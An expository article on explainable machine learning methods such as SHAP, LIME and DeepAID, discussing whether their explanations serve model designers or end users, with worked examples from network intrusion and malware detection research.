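# Designers and users of machine learning models: who explanation methods are for

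## What explanation methods produce, and who designs and uses a model

Explanation methods explain why a machine learning model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Researchers developed them because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine so many numbers that nobody can follow the computation by reading it. The field is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) expect a system's developers and users to want different things from an explanation.

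### From network traffic to an analyst's decision

A company might train a model to flag malicious traffic on its network. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) built a detector of this kind in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security. Their training data came from CTU-13, an open collection of network flow records, each of which summarises one connection between two machines. The malicious records come from virtual machines infected with real malware. Every record has twelve features, including the start time, the connection's state, the number of packets and bytes, and the source and destination ports (numbers that mark the endpoint of the connection on each machine). The detector is a gradient boosting machine, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign flows, was 86.4%.

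Once in operation, such a model takes in a new flow and returns the probability that it is malicious. If the probability is high enough, an alert appears on the analyst's screen. An explanation method computes an account of the prediction, which the analyst reads beside the alert and then dismisses the alert, investigates further, or disconnects the machine. The designer chooses the data, trains and checks the model, and usually builds the explanation tool too. The user is the analyst, who may never have seen a training record.

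*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how the departments that watch company networks divide the work among three tiers of analysts. The first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden threats and does forensic work. The paper cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, led back to a real attack. At that rate, an analyst who opens an explanation is nearly always looking for a good reason to dismiss the alert, but must still notice the rare real attack.

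### Models that people can read, and explanations added afterwards

The designer can avoid much of the problem by building an interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly. Nadeem and colleagues also trained a small decision tree on the same flows. It had nine nodes and a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, less than three points below the larger model, and anyone can trace a flow from the top of the tree to its classification. Whether a model is interpretable depends on more than its type, though. A tree becomes unreadable when it grows large, and Nadeem and colleagues mention work that replaced feature names with integers, which makes even a simple model hard to understand.

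When people cannot read a model, its designer adds a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training. This may be a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, or a statement about features or examples. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. The same calculation can often yield both. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one chart that shows how much each feature contributed to a single prediction of its intrusion detector, and another that ranks the features by the average size of their contributions over all predictions. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at about twenty organisations. None reported deploying a global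 technique, and engineers checked their models one prediction at a time, although one might expect designers to rely on global explanations and users on local ones.

A counterfactual explanation is a local explanation that describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who was refused a loan but would have been granted it with an income of £45,000. In its general form, the explanation states that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and that it would have returned *p*′ if those variables had had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. A bank can give such an explanation without disclosing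 how its model works, because the explanation covers only inputs and outputs. But the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change, so Wachter and colleagues often prefer to offer several counterfactuals.

The same explanation of the network detector's output can be more useful to a designer than to an analyst. Nadeem and colleagues took a benign flow that the model rated 65% likely to be malicious and moved its start time back by four weeks. The model then rated it 94% likely to be benign. This counterfactual is accurate, but it gives the analyst little beyond a reason to distrust the alert. A designer can see from it that the model has learned something about dates, and can repair the training data.

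### Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in one prediction. The best-known version is based on the Shapley value, a way to divide a team's winnings among its players in cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it to build SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as players and the prediction as the winnings.

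Let *F* be the set of all features. For any subset *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output over inputs that share the values of the case at hand on the features in *S* and vary in the rest. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the average output when feature *i* is added to the features already fixed. The fraction weights these changes so that the result equals the average change feature *i* causes when the features are fixed one at a time, taken over every possible order.

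An example with two features shows how it works. Suppose a toy detector checks only whether the destination port is unusual and whether the upload is large, and that all four combinations are equally common.

| Unusual port | Large upload | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0.1 |
| no | no | 0.1 |

An alert arrives for a flow with both features, score 0.9. With nothing fixed, the average score is 0.4. Fixing the unusual port gives an average of 0.7, fixing the large upload gives 0.5, and fixing both gives 0.9. There are two orders, each with weight one half:

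- Port: ½ × (0.7 − 0.4) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.35
- Upload: ½ × (0.5 − 0.4) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.15

The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between the average score of 0.4 and this flow's score of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one way of adding up feature contributions has both this property and two others. The first is that a missing feature receives zero, and the second is that a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

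The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Twelve features, as in the flow records, already have 4,096 subsets, so SHAP usually approximates. Features in network data depend on one another. The total bytes, for example, include the bytes that the source sends. A common shortcut treats features as independent, so it can feed the model flows that no network could produce. Exact values are limited too. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection* warns analysts that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between features and predictions and cannot by themselves prove malicious intent.

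### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from a different idea. A model may be hopelessly complicated overall and still behave almost like a straight line close to one input. Their method, LIME, makes thousands of altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that lie closer to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

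$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, *g* a candidate simple model, π*ₓ* the measure of closeness to the input *x*, 𝓛 the error that *g* makes near *x*, and Ω the complexity of *g*. Whoever sets up the method decides how complex *g* may be, for instance by allowing it only ten features. If the original model bends sharply even close to the input, no straight line will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the software can measure the misfit and show it to the reader.

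SHAP and LIME both return a list of features with numbers, but their lists can differ for the same prediction. For one harmless flow that the detector had flagged as malicious, Nadeem and colleagues found that SHAP gave its largest value, 0.23, to the connection's state, while LIME gave the state 0.01 and ranked the source port first. Across 140 flows, they measured a disagreement rate of 25.5% between the top three features of the two methods. Two analysts investigating the same alert could therefore start in different places if one used SHAP and the other used LIME.

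### Fidelity and understandability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Understandability is how well the intended reader can grasp the explanation and use it correctly. Phillips and colleagues distinguish "explanation accuracy" from "meaningful" explanations in much the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts a related distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, between faithfulness and plausibility. Plausibility is weaker than understandability, since an explanation can convince readers who then misuse it.

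An explanation can have full fidelity and still be useless to its reader. Nadeem and colleagues describe a visual tool that let malware analysts examine the individual paths of a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. The explanation had full fidelity because those paths make up the model. But the forest had about a hundred trees, and exploring them all at once did not help anyone understand what the model was doing.

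The opposite failure is harder to notice, because the reader has no sense of being lost. One phishing detector in the same review displayed the coefficients of a single linear model while it reached its verdicts with several. A subtler case comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Their model has two features that each take the value 0 or 1. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1, whatever the second may be. When the first is 0, the output is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. For the input (1, 1), then, the first feature settles the matter alone. The average output is 3/4; fixing the first feature makes it 1, fixing the second makes it 5/4, and fixing both makes it 1. The Shapley values follow:

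- First feature: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 0
- Second feature: ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4

The feature that decides the prediction gets a Shapley value of zero and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit, even though the arithmetic is correct. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, which is different from identifying the features that determined the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of *v* and propose a different one based on logic. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also reports that this choice changes the attributions substantially. An analyst who sees only the final list of attributions cannot tell that *v* was chosen.

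*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models that explain their own answers, proposes testing an explanation's fidelity by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. The nine-node tree passes this test easily. Nadeem and colleagues found that SHAP lists do worse because they attach a number to an exact value, such as a state of 54, and don't show what effect a slightly different value would have had. When the observers are people, the test also measures whether they can understand the explanation, since one they can't understand won't improve their predictions.

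### Designers, users, adversaries and affected persons

Nadeem and colleagues define the *model designer* as the person responsible for engineering the machine learning pipeline. Designers use explanations during training and validation to verify that the model works as intended. The *model user* is anyone who uses the pipeline to improve an organisation's defences. Users rely on explanations to understand a deployed model's output and make informed decisions. Outside security, the model user could be a loan officer or a doctor. The *adversary* is a person or an automated agent, such as malware, that intends to harm the organisation by compromising the pipeline. An adversary can use explanations to find the model's weaknesses and may also tamper with the explanations.

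These definitions classify people by what they are doing, regardless of job title. Nadeem and colleagues illustrate both of the first two roles with a malware analyst, who is a user when asking why the model flagged a file and a designer when tracing the causes of its errors. Several of the studies they reviewed assume that one person normally holds both roles. Other authors divide the roles more finely, adding executives, auditors and regulators.

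Security researchers write less about the *affected person*, someone about whom another person or a system makes a decision with a model's help. Examples are Wachter and colleagues' loan applicant and an employee whose laptop the analyst disconnects. Affected persons may never see the model or its output. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation could help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show what they could change to get a better result. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "affected person". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 as the new compliance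 date for the obligations on this class of systems. The everyday phrase "end user" can refer to both users and affected persons. Bhatt and colleagues use it for people who make decisions from a model's output and for people whom the model affects.

### When an explanation tool is deployable

Nadeem and colleagues warn that pursuing fidelity without specifying a reader may limit the "deployability" of the resulting methods. They don't define the term, but three tests give it a usable meaning.

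*The tool can run where its users work.* It has to produce an explanation with the time and model access its users have. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a prediction from Inception, a neural network for images. Hardware has improved since, but the gap shows how much the running time depends on the model. Access can matter more than speed. LIME ran the forest on 5,000 altered inputs for each explanation, which a customer can't do if the supplier sends only the final decision.

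Users have to open an explanation tool in their ordinary work, with no researcher watching. Learning the tool also takes time. Nadeem and colleagues cite a simple tool, which plots errors and lists the most anomalous features, that could take analysts a full day to get used to.

To be helpful, an explanation must let users make better decisions than they would with the same alert and no explanation, or equally good ones in less time. Ndichu and colleagues define measures for alert work in general that would apply here: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share that nobody investigates, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A tool that makes analysts feel more certain but leaves all of these measures unchanged has not helped, even if analysts open it often.

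## How explanation methods come to treat designer and user as one person

Nadeem and colleagues trace part of the deployability problem to papers that leave unclear who will read the explanation. Seven researchers searched for studies since 2014 that apply explainable models to security, and at least two examined each paper independently. They selected 75 of more than 300 papers to classify. Six of the 75 treated the designer and user as one person, and another 17 named no intended reader. Together, these 23 papers make up almost a third of the selection.

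Nadeem and colleagues classed 58% of the papers as helping users and 22.3% as helping designers check a model or its explanations. Yet only 14% reported a study with users, and the median study had eight participants. They give the 14% once for the papers that assist users and once for all the literature they reviewed, so the number of studies could be anywhere from six to eleven. They chose the 75 papers to represent each problem area, not at random, so the rate across the field could be higher or lower.

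### The six systems

*The goods, the bads and the uglies* (Angelini, Aniello and colleagues, 2017) presents a visual tool built around AMICO, a system that classifies files people download from the web. Downloads that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad count as "ugly". A security manager can inspect how the system reached its decision on an ugly download and, if satisfied, promote it to good. Overruling a verdict this way is a user's decision. Nadeem and colleagues think the tool should also lead someone to improve the model when an explanation makes no sense. The manager can notice such an explanation, but retraining the classifier requires its code and training data.

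In *Learning from Context*, Kyadige, Rudd and Berlin (2019) of the security company Sophos trained a malware detector on about nine million Windows program files. The detector reads each file's content and its path, the sequence of folders that leads to it. To explain a score with LIME, they split the path into pieces, replaced or deleted a piece at random, and repeated this 5,000 times to see which pieces changed the score. An analyst could use the result to judge an alert, but Kyadige and colleagues used it to check their own model. They found that the detector reacted strongly to folders with names like "malware" and to files named after their own digital fingerprints, which were traces of customers who had downloaded collections of known malware to test the product. Because such samples would have made the detector look better than it was, Kyadige and colleagues removed 25,591 of them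 from their test set, which an analyst at a customer's firm cannot access.

Two of the six similarly use explanations for two purposes, going by Nadeem and colleagues' summaries. Mathews (2019) explains a malware detector's output to help analysts understand why it flagged a file and to check whether the model relies on meaningful features. Wang and colleagues (2020) use SHAP to show analysts which features go with which types of attack, and expect the same findings to guide the design of a better detector. An analyst can act on the first purpose while handling an alert, but the second requires many cases with known answers and the authority to change the model.

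Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA* to improve on LIME for security data. LIME's single linear model treats features as independent, which works badly for program code, where the meaning of a byte depends on its neighbours. LEMNA fits a mixture of several linear models and adds a penalty that makes neighbouring features count as a group. They tested it on a detector of malicious PDF files and on a neural network that finds where functions begin in compiled code. For the network, the explanation is a string of bytes with the most influential ones in colour. A reverse engineer, someone who works out what a program does from its compiled form, can see from the colours whether the network relied on the instructions that usually begin a function.

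Guo and colleagues name machine learning developers as the beneficiaries in their abstract, and security analysts in their section on applications. At the end of that section, they repair a model. For each misclassified case, they took the five features that had misled the model, replaced them with random values, added the altered copies to the training data and retrained the model. On 3,000 PDF files, missed malware fell from 28 files to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. Earlier, however, they argue that their method, LEMNA, must work without access to a model's internals, because people often use pre-trained models whose architecture, parameters or training data they cannot get. These people can read LEMNA's explanations but cannot retrain the model to repair it in this way.

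Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, promise to help "security operators". Their method explains alarms from detectors that have learned only from normal data. One of these is Kitsune, which tries to reconstruct each input from what it has learned and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error 𝓔 reaches a threshold *t*. For an anomaly *x*°, DeepAID searches for a similar input *x*\* that the detector would accept as normal:

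$$\min_{x^*}\; \|x^* - x^\circ\|_2 + \lambda\,\|x^* - x^\circ\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{E}(x^*) < t$$

The first term keeps *x*\* close to the anomaly, and the second counts the features in which the two differ, weighted by λ. The explanation is the list of those differences. For a machine that was scanning its local network, the list included a count of about 100,000 packets in a five-second window, compared with 10,000 for the normal counterpart.

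To demonstrate this, Han and colleagues suppose an operator who already knows what the attack was and wants to see whether the model has learned the right rules. This operator is doing a designer's job, since an analyst with a new alert doesn't know what the attack was, or whether there was one. In a later demonstration, some false alarms came with impossible values, such as a correlation coefficient of about 10²⁸, although no correlation can exceed 1. Han and colleagues read Kitsune's source code, found that it only approximated these features, and rewrote the calculation. False alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while the detector lost 121 of its 66,597 correct detections. Han and colleagues acknowledge that DeepAID needs access to the model's gradients, and defend this as reasonable "when the one seeking interpretations is the model owner".

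### How firm the count is

Sorting the papers by intended reader involved a good deal of judgement. Nadeem and colleagues list a paper by Chakraborty and colleagues on detecting vulnerable code among the 17 without an intended reader, but in the next paragraph they describe it as intended for model designers. They contrast it with a paper by Russell and colleagues, also among the 17, which they describe as intended for users. They list three papers on malware detection as having no intended reader, then cite them as examples of technical explanations for malware analysts. The list also includes a phishing detector that they describe elsewhere in the review as a tool for warning people who browse the web.

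Perhaps these papers never specify a reader and the reviewers inferred one from the task. The two descriptions would then be compatible, but the figure of 17 would also be less worrying, since a paper's reader can be obvious without being stated.

The six entangled cases also vary in how well they fit that label. Nadeem and colleagues use the malware analyst in Mathews's paper as their example of a model user, but later count the paper as entangled. They define the roles by what people do, so a paper that addresses an analyst who both investigates alerts and traces the model's errors doesn't necessarily confuse the roles. It goes wrong if it assumes, without checking, that analysts have the data, code and skills for both tasks. This criticism fits LEMNA and DeepAID well, because both papers promise analysts or operators improvements that depend on retraining a model or rewriting its code.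 It fits Kyadige and colleagues less well, at least in the 2019 version of their paper, where they mostly write as designers checking their own model.

The link to deployment is weaker still, because Nadeem and colleagues did not follow any of the 75 methods into use or compare how papers with and without a named reader fared. They argue that a method will translate poorly to industry if it ignores that designers and users often work in different departments or organisations and have different expertise. They cite one trial in live operations, at Sandia National Laboratories, for the narrower point that knowing how analysts already work helps predict whether a tool will succeed.

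A second review supports the general complaint. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) criticise Nadeem and colleagues for not evaluating the explanation methods they survey. Bhusal and colleagues ran nine methods, including SHAP, LIME and DeepAID, on security tasks and interviewed experts about the results. They concluded that existing methods have very poor usability. This is evidence that the explanations don't suit their readers, but it doesn't show that confusing designers with users is the reason.

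### Why researchers write for themselves

The best-known diagnosis comes from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. They borrow it from Alan Cooper, a software designer who argued that programs are hard to use because programmers make the design decisions and design for themselves. Miller and colleagues think most researchers in explainable AI do the same. These researchers judge an explanation by whether it seems good to them, but they already know what a feature is, how the model was trained and what the numbers mean. The paper's evidence is thin, since it comes from a light scan of the literature that checked how far researchers drew on psychology and the other social sciences. But the mechanism is plausible even for careful researchers, because it is hard to look at an explanation as if one didn't understand it.

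Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe how this happens when engineers hand a model to decision-makers. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The decision-makers can't learn from the list what they want to know, which is why one variable outranks another, what would happen if they intervened, and whether the data hold up under all operating conditions. Paterakis and colleagues draw partly on their own project experience and don't say how often this happens.

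Researchers can also complete a respectable evaluation without showing an explanation to anyone. Han and colleagues require explanations to be "concise and human-readable", and the second term of their formula represents this requirement as a count of features. To score fidelity, they replace the features in the explanation with normal values and record how often the alarm disappears. Guo and colleagues similarly blank out the five features that LEMNA ranks highest. The function detector's output then stayed the same in at most a quarter of cases, so those features clearly affected it. These tests of fidelity are good, fast, inexpensive and repeatable, and they produce scores that researchers can compare across methods. Bhusal and colleagues warn that such scores are misleading on their own, because a method can score well while giving high importance to irrelevant features.

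Testing with people costs much more. Nadeem and colleagues point out that analysts' time is expensive, so many researchers discuss a few examples themselves instead of running a user study. They name five papers that did this, including Angelini and colleagues' and one that Nadeem co-wrote, and warn that authors who do this may be tempted to pick the explanations that worked. They suggest, among other remedies, having other researchers review the usability of new tools at conferences. Researchers could afford this, but the reviewers would again be people who build such tools.

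Besides cost, differences between experts can deter researchers from testing with them. Han and colleagues needed expert feedback to test part of DeepAID but used the labels in two public datasets instead, reasoning that human feedback depends on experience and is "very subjective". Using labels makes the experiment cleaner, but an operator's employer would need to know how experts differ, among other things.

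Estimates of how often researchers test explanation methods with people vary widely. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers whose keywords concerned explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 also contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 did include one, or 0.7% of the total. The method lowers this percentage in two ways. The search would have missed any paper that described its user study in other words, and the 18,254 include papers that merely apply an existing explanation method without claiming to improve on it.

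Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted only papers that introduced a new explanation method. Of some 300 such papers from major conferences, one in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal examples. Nadeem and colleagues' 14% for security is much closer to one in five than to 0.7%. For papers that propose a method, a tenth to a fifth is a more reasonable estimate than "below 1%", but most new methods are still not tested on users. Even a user study may recruit the wrong people, such as students who have taken a machine learning course and can only show whether an explanation is clear to people like the researcher.

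### The same problem in expert systems

Designers of AI systems faced this problem long before neural networks became popular. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built an expert system called MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics by applying rules written down from human experts. As Shortliffe described in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (1976), a doctor could type WHY when the program asked a question, or HOW to learn how it had reached a conclusion, and MYCIN displayed the relevant rules in English. Fidelity was hardly an issue, because the program displayed the same rules it applied.

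The rules did not include the reasons behind them, though, a gap Swartout (1983) addressed in *XPLAIN*. A program that advises on digitalis, a heart drug, may lower the dose when the patient's calcium is high. If its explanations merely translate the code into English, they can include the calcium check and the lower dose, but not the reason, which is that calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. The programmer needed that fact to write the code, but the code runs without it. Swartout had a second program write the advisor from a store of medical facts and principles and record each step, so that the explanations could draw on that record. Swartout also wanted to hide steps that existed only for programming reasons, since they mean nothing to a doctor.

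Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation*, explicitly distinguished the engineers who maintained a system from its end users. They argued that existing explanation facilities suited the engineers far better, because an explanation was little more than a trace of the program's steps, which is what an engineer looking for a faulty rule wants. For end users, they proposed treating explanation as a problem of its own, with a separate process that reorganises the line of reasoning and adds further knowledge of the subject to support the conclusion.

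This makes the explanation easier to understand but somewhat less faithful, since the user reads an argument for the conclusion that may differ from how the system reached it. An engineer who tried to debug the system from such an argument could look in the wrong place. Feature attributions resemble the older traces in that they describe the model's inputs and outputs but leave out the knowledge of networks, medicine or credit that the reader would need to judge whether the model had good reason for its conclusion.

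### The case for a combined tool

Still, there is a serious argument for giving designers and users the same tool. Users see real cases and know things about them that designers don't. For example, one company had filled a folder with malware to test its antivirus product. Its staff would probably have recognised the folder at once in an explanation from Kyadige and colleagues' detector, whereas the designers had to discover the pattern and investigate where it came from. If every analyst can report odd explanations, designers gain many checks on the model that no test set provides.

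Expert systems offer a precedent for treating designer and user as one person. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, described TEIRESIAS, a program that let a specialist who disagreed with an expert system's conclusion trace the explanation back to the faulty or missing rule and correct it on the spot. The user could act as a designer without learning to program, because the explanation and the system consisted of the same rules. A neural network has no such rules, so the analyst reads a list of features instead. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and changing those usually requires new training data and retraining.

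Han and colleagues try to restore this possibility with Distiller, an addition to DeepAID. An analyst reads the explanation of an alarm and attaches a verdict, such as "scanning". Distiller stores the explanation and verdict as a rule in two small state machines, which the analyst can inspect and change. It later applies the verdict to similar alarms, without changing the neural network. In a worked example, after an analyst labels one alarm "scanning", Distiller matches a second, partly similar alarm to that label with a score of only 0.33. Once the analyst labels the second alarm "port scan", Distiller matches each alarm to its own label with a score of 0.83.

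Ten rules that marked false alarms as normal cut the share of normal traffic that set off an alarm from about 8% to between zero and 2.2%, depending on the settings, and raised the share of attacks detected from about 97% to almost 100%. But the test used dataset labels in place of analysts' judgments, so every judgment was as accurate as the labels. Real analysts make mistakes, and a rule that wrongly marks an attack as normal could lead Distiller to let similar attacks through. Han and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on how much the operators know.

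So the combined tool is most useful when users only have to judge cases they understand or report explanations that look wrong. An operator who sees a correlation of 10²⁸ can only report it, and the false alarms will continue until someone with access to Kitsune's code receives the report and rewrites the calculation.

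## What designers use explanations for

A designer who sees an odd explanation can change the training data, the features or the code. Explanations therefore help designers find spurious features, trace errors, check a model before release and watch for drift. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use. Drift is a change in the incoming data that makes a trained model less accurate over time. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners, most of them in Germany, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, and three described explanation as a debugging tool for developers.

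Nadeem and colleagues found examples of these tasks in security research. Chua and colleagues checked whether a neural network that recovers function types from compiled programs relied on the instructions an expert would look at. Chen and colleagues used SHAP to find out which kinds of words set off a voice assistant by mistake, then designed a more robust one. CADE, a method for explaining drift, alters the features of a new malware sample to find which combination most affects its distance from the training data. Marino and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to misclassified samples that would have led an intrusion detector to classify them correctly, and hoped to use the results to improve the detector. Nadeem and colleagues question this last step because the samples came from the test set, which no longer measures a model fairly once its designer has used it to improve the model.

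### Two shortcuts in the botnet detector

Nadeem and colleagues demonstrate how to find spurious features on their botnet detector, the gradient boosting machine with a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. They imagine a designer who has some idea of how an infected machine behaves and wants to know whether the model has learned something similar. A plot of SHAP values showed that the model relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the start time. The destination port can be a sensible clue, since it often indicates which service a machine is contacting, but the source port and start time are shortcuts.

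Start time is a count of seconds since 1970, so every flow that arrives after the training data ends has a value outside the range in that data. A model built from decision trees treats such a flow as if it had arrived at the end of the recording. The model had partly learned when the attacks in the dataset took place, so changing only the date could reverse its classification of a flow. Moving the benign flow described earlier back four weeks changed the model's output from 65% likely to be malicious to 94% likely to be benign.

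The source port is usually an arbitrary number that the operating system assigns to a connection. In CTU-13, however, the virtual machines used only a small set of port numbers, so the number helped identify flows from the infected machines. There is no reason to expect a real infected laptop to use the same port numbers.

When Nadeem and colleagues retrained the model without the two features, dates and port numbers, its balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, so the two features had supplied about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Nadeem and colleagues call the change an improvement, because the training and test flows came from the same dataset. Dates and port numbers helped on both, but would be useless or misleading on a company's own network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026)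 describes the same problem in other fields, where test data often contain the training data's spurious correlations and average accuracy overstates how well a model generalises.

This is good evidence that the 86.4% was inflated. It is weaker evidence that the retrained model would catch more attacks on other networks, since Nadeem and colleagues report no test on their traffic. Still, the designer now knows about a problem that wasn't visible in the accuracy score. Standard feature selection would probably have missed it too, because it keeps features that predict the label well. Nadeem and colleagues say that several recent and fairly popular papers use the same faulty features.

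### Joining an explanation to the training data

Errors can be harder to trace than shortcuts. In the false alarm described earlier, over which SHAP and LIME differed, SHAP gave the largest values to the connection's state, coded 54, and to the 186 bytes that the source had sent. The numbers 54 and 186 mean little by themselves, but Nadeem and colleagues looked them up in the training data and found that both occurred almost exclusively in malicious flows. The harmless flow happened to share them. An analyst could read the same SHAP list but would usually have no training data to compare it with.

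They also examined an attack that the detector had missed. Destination port 3389, which Windows machines use for remote desktop connections, had by far the largest SHAP value, 0.54. Attackers often target this service, but the port had pushed the prediction towards benign. The reason was again the training data, since most of the remote desktop traffic in CTU-13 came from benign hosts. The tables use colour to show which way a feature pushed, so a designer who took the plus sign before 0.54 to mean "malicious" would have misread the direction of the effect.

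Removing the two shortcuts did not fix this second problem. In the retrained model, port 3389 still came first in both the SHAP and LIME explanations of the missed attack. To correct the bias, a designer would probably need more varied examples of remote desktop traffic. Paterakis and colleagues argue that explanations should cover the data, the analysis set-up and the model's quality as well as its outputs, and these two errors support their argument.

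### When explanation methods disagree

A designer who had used only LIME would probably not have found the cause of the false alarm. LIME gave almost no weight to the state or the source bytes, so the designer would have had no reason to look up either value. But LIME ranked the two shortcuts, the source port and the start time, highest, while SHAP ranked them fifth and third. LEMNA gave one type-of-service field a coefficient of 1 and almost nothing to the other features it listed. Nadeem and colleagues had not tuned LEMNA for this kind of data, and left it out of their analysis.

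Nadeem and colleagues measured a 25.5% disagreement rate across 140 flows. If that is the average share of top-three features that differ, the two lists usually shared about two of their three features, and the false alarm, where they shared only one, was a worse case than most. Nadeem and colleagues took their measure from Krishna and colleagues (2022), who interviewed 25 data scientists about what they called the disagreement problem. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. Designers may also find that two methods select mostly the same features but rank them differently. In a credit-risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's first feature was SHAP's eleventh.

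SHAP and LIME compute different quantities, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such methods have no reason to agree. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that dependence between features is enough to produce disagreement, even in a model where the features do not interact. Nadeem and colleagues may therefore be too harsh when they say the disagreement reveals a mismatch between the model and its explanations. A designer has more reason to worry when a single method gives different answers under the same settings. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers sorted numerical features into bins and compared the explanations before and after. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did when the researchers ran LIME again.

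Small LIME weights can also mislead designers. In almost all of the 140 flows, the weights were very low for every feature. Nadeem and colleagues think this reflects low confidence in the prediction, given its surroundings, but a designer might conclude that none of the features matters much and that similar flows would receive the same label. A straight line fitted to a jagged surface can be nearly flat even though the prediction changes sharply a short distance away. Checking how well the line fits should help, but it isn't a complete safeguard. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports that LIME's measure of fit stayed almost constant while its attributions changed.

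Retraining can change the list as well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three SHAP features differed, and in 8.0% all three did. Sex might be among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a set of boosted trees that gives the same answer. A designer who replaces one with the other has to repeat the check.

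### The case for interpretable models

Nadeem and colleagues think the disagreement makes a strong case for interpretable models from the start. They also expect such models to cost less accuracy in security than in other fields, partly because spurious features are so common there. Their own results suggest a different conclusion:

| Balanced accuracy | With start time and source port | Without them |
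|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | 86.4% | 74.4% |
| Decision tree | 83.6% | 58.1% |
| Difference | 2.8 points | 16.3 points |

The tree came close to the larger model only when both could use the shortcuts. A very small tree has room for a few splits on date and port number, but apparently not for whatever else distinguishes botnet traffic. Without the shortcuts, the tree was eight points better than guessing, which is too little for a company to rely on. The 2.8-point difference is therefore poor evidence that security models can be made interpretable with little loss of performance.

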